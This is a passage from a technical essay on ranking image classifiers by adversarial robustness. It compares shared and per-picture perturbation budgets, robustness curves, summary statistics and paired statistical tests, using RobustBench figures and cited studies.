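The simplest alternative to setting budgets from a reference model is to use one ε for every model and every image. Each model's score then depends only on its own distances, so an evaluator can add a model later without changing the existing scores. Adding a model to a common-correct comparison, by contrast, can change all of them.

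RobustBench works this way. *VanillaBench* counted 186 robust models in four of its rankings in July 2026. Each ranking has a single budget, and the accuracies below are averages over its models, in per cent:

| Test set and norm | Budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 |
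| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

The most robust model in the first ranking has 75.28 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. None of the CIFAR-10 models in this count is newer than 2024, so the rankings may leave out more recent methods.

RobustBench accepts only models whose output generally responds to tiny changes in the input, that use no randomness, and that run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make it harder for an attack to find a good direction without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude some randomised defences that have provable guarantees. RobustBench tests every accepted model with AutoAttack, and its maintainers welcome results from attacks that other researchers have adapted to a particular model.

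In a close ranking, a small departure from the shared budget can change the order. In a late-2020 version of the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, a few entries are listed as using an ε of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of them, in 15th place, led the next model by 53.57 to 53.51 per cent. If its accuracy fell by five points for each extra 1/255, a plausible rate for such models, it would have scored about half a point lower at the full budget and ranked below the next model.

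### When the choice of budget decides the winner

A shared budget gives no model a special role, but someone still has to choose it, and the choice can change which model leads. In the eight-picture example, B leads A by 6/8 to 5/8 at a budget of 4/255, and A leads B by 2/8 to 1/8 at 9.5/255.

This also happens with real models. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* compares several classifiers of handwritten digits. One is a network adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Another, Binary ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), rounds every pixel to black or white, then uses a separate generative model of each digit to find the digit that best explains the image. The adversarially trained network is ahead at 0.3, with 88 per cent accuracy compared with 77, but Binary ABS would be well ahead at 0.35.

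The median distances show how abruptly the order changes. A model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent at its median distance, which is 0.34 for the adversarially trained network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The adversarially trained network therefore loses 38 points of accuracy between 0.30 and 0.34, just above its training budget. Its advantage at 0.3 resembles that of a reference model when c is slightly below 1, because in both cases the budget is just below many of the model's distances. But the adversarially trained network gained its advantage through training that increased those distances, whereas a reference model gets it from the rule alone.

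*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found a reversal between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Under white-box attacks, TRADES is more accurate than PGD-AT at an ε of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The usual single numbers don't show this. Against one iterative attack, TRADES has the larger median distance (0.037 compared with 0.030) and the higher accuracy at 8/255 (56.8 compared with 48.3 per cent). This reversal probably matters less than the one on digits, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget, and changes that large can badly damage a CIFAR-10 picture.

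Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found reversals at much smaller budgets. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with only two convolutional layers, trained by different methods. Converted from errors to accuracies, in per cent, their results for four robust training methods are:

| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin penalty with adversarial training | Margin penalty for two norms |
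|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last, by one point, at 8/255. These networks are weak by RobustBench's standards, but all three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

Many papers would report only one row of such a table. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few, and five covered the range of budgets extensively. Three of those last five analysed randomised smoothing, a defence that naturally produces a guaranteed radius for each picture.

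Testing at a few more budgets may not settle the ranking either. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. A version of their construction needs only seven points on a line. Three belong to the left-hand class, at −11, −15 and −15, and four to the right-hand class, at 13, 13, 17 and 17. The first classifier's boundary is at −10 and the second's is at 10, so both classify every point correctly. The left-hand points are 1, 5 and 5 away from the first boundary, and the right-hand points are 3, 3, 7 and 7 away from the second. All other distances are over 20.

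| Budget | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 6/7 | 6/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Second classifier | 7/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

The lead changes at every step, and more points would allow more changes. The lead doesn't necessarily change this often between real networks, but Risse and colleagues found several crossings among the robustness curves of networks they trained or downloaded from earlier studies.

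### Drawing the whole curve

Because of these reversals, both *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and Risse and colleagues recommend robustness curves as the main way to compare models. To draw one, an evaluator measures a model's distance on every picture, enters zero for the pictures it already misclassifies, and sorts the results. The curve begins at the model's clean accuracy. With n pictures, it then drops by 1/n at each picture's distance. For A and B in the eight-picture example, it passes through these points:

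| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 7/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

B leads at budgets from 2 up to 3 and from 4 up to 7. A leads only from 9 up to 10, and they tie at all other budgets. An evaluator who tested only at 9.5 would find A's lead and miss B's, which covers four times as much of the budget range.

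A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one run on each picture. A fixed-budget attack has to be run repeatedly on each picture, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Both methods give only an upper bound on the true curve, though an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks can bring it closer. Risse and colleagues warn that computing the curve takes a great deal of computation for the best models and large test sets.

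A leaderboard entry gives two points on a model's curve, its clean accuracy at a budget of zero and its robust accuracy at the shared budget. If one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher robust accuracy, their curves must cross between those budgets. In the late-2020 ranking, the fourth model had 88.25 per cent clean and 60.04 per cent robust accuracy, and the fifth had 89.69 and 59.53. The fifth model was more accurate under sufficiently small attacks, but these figures don't show at what budget the fourth became more accurate.

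Each curve also applies to only one norm, and two models that are equally robust under one norm can differ widely under another. For a linear classifier, changing the norm stretches the whole curve horizontally by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. For example, two linear classifiers might both have decision boundaries at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image. If one spreads its weights evenly over all 3,072 input values, its ℓ2 distance is about 5.5, which is √3072 times as large. If the other uses only one input value, its ℓ2 distance is still 0.1.

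Risse and colleagues found a milder case among trained networks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a network trained against ℓ2 changes was more robust than one trained for several norms, but at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 the order reversed.

### What a single number keeps

Readers often want one number per model, such as the mean distance. The mean distance equals the whole area under the robustness curve, because a picture with distance d counts as robust at every budget from zero up to d and adds d/n to the area, where n is the number of pictures. If the evaluator stops at a limit L, the picture adds the smaller of d and L, divided by n. Dividing the total area up to L by L gives the average robust accuracy over budgets from zero to L.

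For A and B, with distances in units of 1/255, the summaries are:

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean distance | 5.9 | 6.25 |
| Average robust accuracy, budgets 0 to 8 | 64% | 70% |

All three favour B, and none records that A leads between 9 and 10.

A few extreme distances barely affect the median, but it shows only where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In the digit study, a conventional network that rounds its inputs to black or white has the same median ℓ∞ distance as the adversarially trained network (0.34), but at a budget of 0.3 its accuracy is 64 per cent, compared with 88 for the adversarially trained network. The median can also rank models differently from accuracy at a fixed budget. Under ℓ2 changes, the adversarially trained network has a larger median than Binary ABS (1.4 compared with 1.3), but lower accuracy at a budget of 1.5 (35 per cent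 compared with 39).

The mean uses every distance, so a few large ones can dominate it. If A's largest distance rose from 12 to 36, its mean would rise from 5.9 to 8.9 without any change in its accuracy at budgets below 12. The mean also requires a finite distance for every picture, and the attack sometimes may not find one. Stopping at a limit L solves both problems, because any picture that survives beyond L counts as L. But the evaluator then has to choose L, and that choice can change which model ranks higher, just as the choice of ε can.

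Pictures that a model misclassifies before the attack lower all of these summaries, to different degrees. Each such picture counts as zero in the mean, so the mean over all pictures is the clean accuracy multiplied by the mean over the correctly classified ones. A model with 90 per cent clean accuracy and a mean of 6 on its correct pictures gets 5.4 overall. A model with 70 per cent and a mean of 7 gets 4.9, so the models' order depends on whether the evaluator includes the misclassified pictures. The same is true of the area under the curve up to a limit.

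The effect on the median is less regular. For a model with 66.6 per cent clean accuracy, the average in the CIFAR-100 ranking, the median is the budget at which the attack has overturned a quarter of the model's correct answers. At 95 per cent clean accuracy, the attack must overturn nearly half of them to reach the median. If clean accuracy is below 50 per cent, the median is zero however well the model resists attacks on the images it classifies correctly.

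### A comparison at four budgets

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested their models with AutoAttack at four budgets instead of one. Their training method, SIP-AT, uses a map of the parts of each image that matter most for classifying it. The attack may change only the rest of the image during training, so the model can still learn from fragile but informative details in the important parts. During testing, the attack may change every pixel.

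On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, the accuracies over five runs, in per cent, were:

| Budget | Standard adversarial training | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| 1/255 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| 2/255 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| 4/255 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| 8/255 | 45.5 | 36.5 |

SIP-AT is more robust than standard adversarial training at 1/255, about equally robust at 2/255, and less robust from 4/255 upward. Redgrave and Czajka describe SIP-AT's robustness at the larger budgets as comparable or improved, but that description doesn't fit this network, where SIP-AT trails by nine points at 8/255.

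The curve also shows that SIP-AT leads at 1/255 only because its clean accuracy is higher. Between no attack and 1/255, SIP-AT loses 4.8 points and standard adversarial training loses 3.8. SIP-AT also loses more at every larger budget.

If we join the measured points with straight lines, the average accuracy over budgets from zero to 2/255 is 81.1 per cent for SIP-AT and 80.0 per cent for standard adversarial training. From zero to 8/255, it is 62.5 per cent for SIP-AT and 65.7 per cent for standard adversarial training. The ranking by area under the curve therefore depends on the largest budget included. The estimated medians, about 6.0/255 for SIP-AT and 7.1/255 for standard adversarial training, give the same ranking as the longer range.

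Whether and where the curves cross varies with the network and dataset. With a ResNet-18 on the same data, SIP-AT scores highest at every budget, though its lead over the runner-up shrinks to 0.2 points at 8/255. With a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, SIP-AT has the highest clean accuracy, but a method that trains on milder attacks leads from 1/255 to 4/255, and TRADES leads at 8/255.

In their results on photographs of birds, the median doesn't distinguish between two ResNet-50s, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with a method called PART. The models have clean accuracies of 34.6 and 46.7 per cent respectively, both below 50 per cent, so both medians are zero. Yet at a budget of 1/255, PART keeps 38.0 per cent accuracy and standard adversarial training keeps 27.8 per cent.

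Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether an attacker had altered photographs of birds. Participants missed most of the smallest changes but noticed most changes of 4/255 or more, and over 80 per cent of those of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at small budgets deserves more weight, especially where a human operator might spot a larger change. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the small-budget end of the curve in such settings. But the participants knew they were looking for alterations, and the photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the thresholds may not apply to CIFAR-10's 32-pixel pictures.

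### Does a shared budget ignore differences between pictures?

The main objection to a fixed ε is that some images take a larger perturbation than others to fool a model. At ε = 8/255, an image that the model misclassifies after a perturbation of 1/255 counts the same as one that takes 7/255. The robustness curve removes this part of the objection because each image affects the curve at its own distance, meaning the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Each model has its own curve, so distances measured on one model never limit attacks on another.

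The difference is clear if we again halve or double all of A's distances and leave B alone. With budgets of 0.9 times A's distances, A scored 7/7 on its correctly classified pictures in every case, and only B's score changed. With a shared budget of 5/255 on all eight pictures, the scores are:

| A's distances | A's robust accuracy | B's robust accuracy | A's mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1/8 | 5/8 | 2.9 |
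| Original | 4/8 | 5/8 | 5.9 |
| Doubled | 6/8 | 5/8 | 11.75 |

A's improvement now appears in A's own score and B's score stays the same.

The curve doesn't show how the models' distances compare on each picture. Models B and C, which have the same distances in a different order, have identical curves. This is an advantage in a ranking, because C no longer benefits from being weak on the same pictures as A. But someone who wants to combine two models would need to know whether they fail on the same pictures, so the evaluator has to publish the distance for each picture and model.

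More seriously, the curve treats a larger distance as better regardless of what the picture shows after the change. Suppose a change of 3/255 turns picture 1 from a bird into a deer. Model B's distance on this picture is 6/255, so it still answers "bird" for the deer, and its curve counts that answer as correct at every budget between 3/255 and 6/255.

Measurements by Risse and colleagues give a rough check on how large a perturbation can get before a robustness curve stops being meaningful. They found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two pictures of different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. CIFAR-10 classifiers must start trading accuracy against robustness at half the smallest distance, about 0.135, because the neighbourhoods of the two closest pictures start to overlap there. Risse and colleagues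 put this point at the full distance, where a change is large enough to turn one picture into the other. For traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, barely above the customary budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

These figures come from the closest pair in each dataset, so we can't infer much from them about the other pictures. They also leave out images that aren't in the dataset, such as the deer near the bird. Cutting every curve off at the same limit can't fully solve the problem, because a limit low enough for the bird would exclude larger changes that leave other pictures recognisable. Each picture would need its own limit, based on where its true class changes and not on where any of the compared models fails.

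## Can per-sample budgets be kept without giving one model a special role?

The bias comes from taking the budgets from one of the ranked models, not from varying them between pictures. An evaluator could instead take them from each compared model in turn, from models outside the comparison, from the data, or from human judgement. Researchers have tried parts of these designs, but all four are still only proposals for ranking models by robustness.

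### Every model takes a turn as the reference

For each pair of models f and r, the evaluator finds the share of the common-correct subset on which

d_f(x) > c × d_r(x)

This is f's score under r's budgets. It requires no extra attacks, because the evaluator already has every model's distance on every picture. In the eight-picture example, models A, B and C all classify pictures 1 to 6 correctly. With c = 0.9, their scores on those six are:

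| Model tested | Budgets from A | Budgets from B | Budgets from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| B | 3/6 | – | 3/6 |
| C | 5/6 | 3/6 | – |

The diagonal is blank because every model would score 6/6 under its own budgets. The fair way to compare two models is by the score each gets under the other's budgets. C scores 5/6 under A's budgets and A scores 3/6 under C's, so C ranks above A, while A and B tie.

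The same comparison corrects the ranking of the digit classifiers net_256x2 and relu_9_200. The less robust net_256x2 had ranked first under its own budgets. When each network is tested under the other's budgets, relu_9_200 scores about 96 per cent and net_256x2 about 11 per cent.

At c = 1, each score is a paired win rate, the share of pictures on which fooling f takes a larger change than fooling r. A and B each win on 3 of the 6 pictures. C beats A on 3, loses on 1 and ties on 2.

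A win doesn't depend on whose distance sets the budget. On picture 1, A's distance is 2 and B's is 6. Both survive any budget below 2, and both fail at 6 or more. A fails and B survives at every budget from 2 up to but not including 6. An evaluator could therefore use the geometric mean of the distances, √(2 × 6) ≈ 3.5, which treats the two models identically. With three models, one budget per picture is no longer enough to rank them. If their distances are 2, 4 and 6, a budget of 3 separates the first model from the other two but not those two from each other.

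Win rates answer a narrow question, namely how often one model is harder to fool than another on the same picture. They ignore the size of each win, and they don't always produce a ranking. Suppose three models have these distances:

| Picture | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

X beats Y on two of the three pictures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, but all three models have the same robustness curve.

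An evaluator can account for the size of the wins by averaging the ratio of the two distances, but an ordinary average favours whichever model is in the numerator. On pictures 1 to 6, the average of B's distance divided by A's is 1.28, and the average of A's divided by B's is 1.03, so each model appears more robust than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, giving 1.09 for B over A and 1/1.09, or 0.92, for A over B.

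### Budgets from an outside panel

An evaluator can also set each picture's budget to c times the median distance for a panel of models that aren't in the ranking. A model's score is then the share of pictures on which it withstands a given fraction of the change that typically fools the panel. No ranked model's score is fixed in advance, and adding a model to the ranking doesn't change the budgets.

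The median is a better choice than the largest or smallest distance in the panel. Adding a model can only raise the largest distance or lower the smallest, so budgets based on either would drift as the panel grew, even if the new models were no different from the old ones. The largest distance determines which pictures are universally attackable in Raina and Gales's sense. The smallest determines which are what they call universally robust, meaning that every distance exceeds a more generous threshold.

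A panel can still favour a ranked model that resembles it. To see how much, suppose that the logarithm of a model's distance on a picture is the sum of three independent parts. One is common to all models, one is common to the model's family of architectures, and one is peculiar to the model. Let the last two have a standard deviation of 0.3 each, and let the budget be half the geometric mean of the panel's distances. For models that are exactly as robust as the panel, the scores in per cent are:

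| Panel | Model from family F | Model from family G | Model from family H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model from F | 95 | 88 | 88 |
| Ten models from F | 99 | 91 | 91 |
| Five from F, five from G | 97 | 97 | 92 |

Going from one model to ten raises every score, but the gap grows slightly, from 7 points to 8. Averaging over more models removes effects peculiar to each model but not those they share. A mixed panel puts F and G on equal terms but still handicaps H, so a new kind of architecture would look less robust than it is. When c is above 1, the bias reverses and resembling the panel becomes a disadvantage. An evaluator can check for this bias by repeating the test with panels from different families and seeing whether the ranking holds.

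The closest worked precedent comes from ordinary accuracy tests. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) considers tests that became harder because their designers kept adding items that earlier models got wrong. The paper measures an item's difficulty as the average error of a population of models. Those models must use techniques that existed before the designers began adding hard items, so that the population doesn't depend on the test it is meant to correct.

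They then calculate a model's accuracy separately at each level of difficulty, h. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

accuracy = sum over h of (share of items at difficulty h) × (accuracy at difficulty h)

If the designers drew the extra hard items at random from the original items of the same difficulty, only the share of items at each difficulty has changed. An evaluator can weight the model's accuracy at each difficulty by the original share to recover the accuracy that the model would have had on the original test.

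Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They set aside a quarter of each dataset as the original version and used the rest as a source of hard items. One altered version was half original items and half the hardest items from the source. Another took equal numbers of hard items from each class, and a third also removed the easiest original items. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler, fully connected network on each version, with 20 repetitions, and sorted the items into five levels of difficulty. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

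| Dataset and network | Alteration | Accuracy on altered test | Accuracy on original test | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hard items added | 69.1 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hard items added, easiest removed | 67.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Hard items added | 26.6 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Hard items added | 57.3 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
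| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Hard items added, classes balanced | 65.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 |

The recovered figures are within a point of the measured ones except in the last row, where the correction overshoots by almost four points. Balancing the classes changed which kinds of clothing appeared at each level of difficulty, so the altered items no longer represented the original ones. Panel budgets have a similar weakness, since two pictures with the same panel distance may be hard for different reasons.

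These experiments used unaltered pictures and no attacker, so they support using an outside population to measure difficulty, but not to set budgets. They do suggest a safer use for a panel. An evaluator could group pictures by the panel's distance and report each model's robust accuracy at one fixed ε within each group. The panel would decide only which group a picture belongs to. Even if the panel resembled one of the ranked models, that model's accuracies across the groups, weighted by group size, would still add up to its ordinary robust accuracy.

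### Budgets from the data

A dataset can provide budgets without any model. The simplest rule sets each picture's budget to a fixed fraction c of its distance to the nearest picture of another class. The score then measures how often a model keeps its answer when an attacker can change each picture by up to its budget.

If c is below one half, the neighbourhoods of pictures from different classes don't overlap, so a perfect score is possible in principle. A classifier that stored the whole test set and copied the nearest picture's label would achieve it.

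Pixel distances between photographs are very large compared with the changes that fool a model. Risse and colleagues argue that budgets should reflect the characteristics of the dataset, but their closest pair of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes is 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. With c at one half, every picture would have a budget of at least 0.135, more than four times the customary 8/255, and most current models would probably score close to zero. Giving the pictures in that closest pair a budget of 8/255 would require a c of about 0.12, and the data give no reason to choose that value over another.

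A large pixel distance between two classes also doesn't mean that people can easily tell them apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses distances between samples of two classes to calculate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at a given budget. The ℓ2 budget needed to force every classifier down to chance was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated than handwritten digits, although classifiers are far more accurate on the digits.

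Budgets from nearest neighbours also depend on which pictures are in the dataset. Adding pictures can only bring the nearest picture of another class closer, so budgets shrink as the dataset grows. If someone has given two nearly identical pictures different labels by mistake, both get a budget close to zero.

A more refined rule takes account of the direction of a change as well as its size. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure called Projected Displacement (PD). For a picture x, they take 50 representative training pictures from each of the other classes. The direction from x to each such picture x̃ is "unsafe", because going far enough along it changes the class. The threat of a change δ is

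the largest value, over all x̃, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ × ‖x̃ − x‖₂)

where u is the direction from x to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture in that direction. A threat of 1 means that the change covers half the distance to some picture of another class. If there were only one such picture, at a distance of 10, a change of length 4 straight towards it would have a threat of 0.8. At an angle of 60 degrees to that direction, the threat would be 0.4, and a change directly away from it would have none.

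In their example, a photograph of a rose hip undergoes four changes with the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255. Three leave the fruit recognisable, and the fourth produces a picture of another class:

| Change | PD threat |
|---|---|
| Stronger colours | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 1.30 |
| Change to another class | 3.16 |

No ℓ∞ budget could separate the last change from the others, but a PD limit of 2 would. A limit of 1 would wrongly exclude the motion blur. In a larger test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Many of these corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the difference between pictures of two classes. Most had a low threat under PD, while the changes of class had a high one. Strong fog, snow and frost also had a high threat, which the researchers attribute to how much of the image they hide.

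They also retested six models from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and then pulled each change back until its PD threat was also at most 16/255. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | ℓ∞ limit only | ℓ∞ and PD limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25 | 32 |
| Swin-B | 12 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9 | 19 |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5 | 13 |
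| XCiT-L12 | 4 | 17 |

XCiT-L12 moves from last place to fifth, possibly because the ℓ∞ attack relied more on unsafe directions against it than against ViT-S-ConvStem. But the attack didn't search within the smaller set of changes, and a search designed for that set might lower some scores more than others. The PD limit is also hard to interpret. The theoretical argument for PD is about a limit of 1, at which a perfect classifier would never fail if the exact class boundaries were known. A limit of 16/255 is about 0.06, so the attacker can move only about 3 per cent of the way to any representative picture.

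The basic version of PD sets its limits from pixel values and labels, so the limits are the same for every model and don't depend on any of them. Refinements can make the limits depend on a model. One variant counts only the changes to the main object, which a neural network called SAM locates in each picture. If a ranked model were built on SAM, or made similar mistakes about where objects end, the limits might favor it. In the retest, this variant changed no score by more than one point. The same risk arises if an evaluator uses a network's activations to measure the distance between pictures, or uses a ranked model to correct the labels.

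### Budgets from human judgement

When choosing ε, most researchers have in mind a limit beyond which the picture would show something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A budget of c × ε*(x), with c below 1, would test whether a model keeps its answer under changes too small to alter the true label.

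To find such changes for MNIST, they took training digits of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and chose the one closest to the original digit. They used this to build an altered digit within the permitted size. No classifier took part in the search. They then showed the results to a group of people, and counted the class as changed if more than 70 per cent agreed on the same new label. They made 100 altered digits automatically for each norm and also made some by hand:

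| Permitted ℓ∞ change | Class changed, automatic | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the usual choice for MNIST, is therefore too large for at least a fifth of these digits, and 0.4 is too large for most of them. The true shares could be higher, because a better search might have changed the class of more digits. A better search might also have found smaller class-changing perturbations, so the size of any perturbation found is only an upper bound on ε*(x), and a budget calculated from it could still be too large.

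The mistake can greatly inflate a score. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier proven to keep its correct answer on 87 per cent of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. When digits were altered within that limit, the classifier agreed with people on 60 per cent of those altered automatically and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand. It kept the original label after the digit had become a different one, and the robustness test counted this as success.

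Human budgets correct that error but introduce another. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A budget below 19 excludes the pineapple but also excludes the noise, which a good classifier should withstand, so no single radius can separate the two. They prove that constructing a distance that always separates such changes is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because one could use that distance to classify any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

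People also disagree about whether an altered picture has changed class. In an earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), participants agreed that 14 altered digits had changed class and that 74 had not, which apparently left 12 out of 100 undecided. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a disputed picture counts as changed. Collecting judgements at several perturbation sizes for every picture would also be expensive. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) recruited 349 people to judge altered digits, but used the results to support a single distortion limit for all the digits.

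It takes less work to show people only the changes that fooled a model. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) did this for four ImageNet classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They used a generative network to produce each picture, then altered the network's activations by increasing amounts until the classifier gave a particular wrong label. Five judges voted on whether the original picture showed the intended class, and those who had accepted it voted on the altered one. On average, the judges rejected 53 of about 192 originals. If the alteration had changed the class the picture showed, Dunn and colleagues recorded no suitable change for that picture.

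That last rule could favour models that are already robust. Fooling them takes larger changes, which are more likely to alter the class, so more of the attacks on them would count as failures. Another change of about the same size might have fooled the model without altering the class, but the search stopped at the first change that fooled it. To use this approach for a ranking, an evaluator would need to continue the search after each rejection and give up at the same point for every model.

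### Is the difference larger than chance?

All the models are tested on the same images, whichever rule sets the budgets, so a statistical test should compare them image by image. At a given budget, McNemar's test counts only the images on which one model withstands the attack and the other fails. If the two models were equally robust, each would withstand the attack on about half of these images.

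Models D and E, for example, survived attack on 36 and 42 of their 60 shared pictures. If E survived on all 36 of D's pictures and six more, then E alone survived on 6 pictures and D alone on 0. Equally robust models would produce a split that uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. If both models survived on only 32 of the same pictures, the counts are 10 and 4, and equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time. The two scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each picture.

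McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a difference between two models, but it can't detect whether the budgets favor one of them. Suppose A sets the budgets with c = 0.9, and an equally robust model B fails on 42 of 100 shared pictures while A fails on none. The test would put the probability of this difference arising by chance at less than one in a trillion, even though the budget rule alone produced it.

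With measured distances, an evaluator can test more than survival at one budget. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the pictures by the size of the difference between the two models, then adds up the ranks of the pictures on which each model does better and compares the totals. For A and B on pictures 1 to 6, the totals are 10 for A and 11 for B if we subtract the distances, but 11 for A and 10 for B if we subtract their logarithms. Neither result is close to significant, but the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the distances. Logarithms fit better with comparisons based on ratios.

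A paired bootstrap gives a range for the win rate or geometric mean ratio instead of a yes-or-no answer. The evaluator draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. Each image keeps its distances for all the models, and its budget if it has one. The evaluator calculates the statistic for that sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is an approximate confidence interval. If the budgets come from a panel, this interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of images. To include the uncertainty from the choice of panel, the evaluator has to resample the panel's models too.

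Comparing the distances themselves is usually more sensitive than counting wins. With 1,000 pictures and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm of the ratio, the geometric mean ratio has a margin of error of about 3 per cent. A model that is 3 per cent more robust by this measure would win on about 52.4 per cent of the pictures. That is 2.4 points above an even split, which is within the win rate's margin of error of about 3.1 points.

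Ranking many models requires a stricter significance threshold. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and if all the models were equally robust, a 5 per cent threshold would still produce four or five apparently significant differences. The test results also apply only to the particular networks tested, so comparing two training methods requires training several networks with each.

Sometimes an attack finds no successful change to a picture at any size it tries. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a competition that matched submitted models against submitted attacks, recorded the size of the smallest successful change that the five best attacks found for each picture, or a conservative upper bound if all five failed. It scored each model by the median of these sizes. As long as the attacks succeed on more than half the pictures, the median is the same whatever large value replaces the missing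 sizes. A mean or a geometric mean ratio would depend on that value.

Many paired comparisons can be decided without the missing distance. If the search on pictures 1 to 6 had stopped at 9.5, it would have found no successful change for either model on picture 5, or for A on picture 6. B's distance on picture 6 is 9, so A still wins there. Only picture 5 is undecided, which leaves three wins for A, two for B and one unknown. Counting picture 5 as a win for each model in turn shows whether it could change the ranking. Dropping every picture with a missing distance would be worse, because it would discard A's win on picture 6 and, in general, the pictures on which the models are most robust.

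## How do imperfect attacks distort the comparison?

The worked examples so far assumed that an evaluator knows every distance exactly. In practice the distances come from attacks, which can overstate them. Suppose an attack overstates the reference model A's distance on a picture by a factor k_A, which is 1 for a perfect attack. The budget is then

ε(x) = c × k_A × d_A(x)

The worse the attack works on A, the larger the changes that every other model has to withstand.

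In the eight-picture example, suppose the attack measures all of A's distances as twice their true values but measures B's exactly. With c = 0.9, the budget rises from 1.8 to 3.6 on picture 1 and from 10.8 to 21.6 on picture 6. Of the seven pictures that A classifies correctly, B now survives only on picture 1, so its score falls from 3/7 to 1/7. B's score fell by the same amount when A really became twice as robust, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

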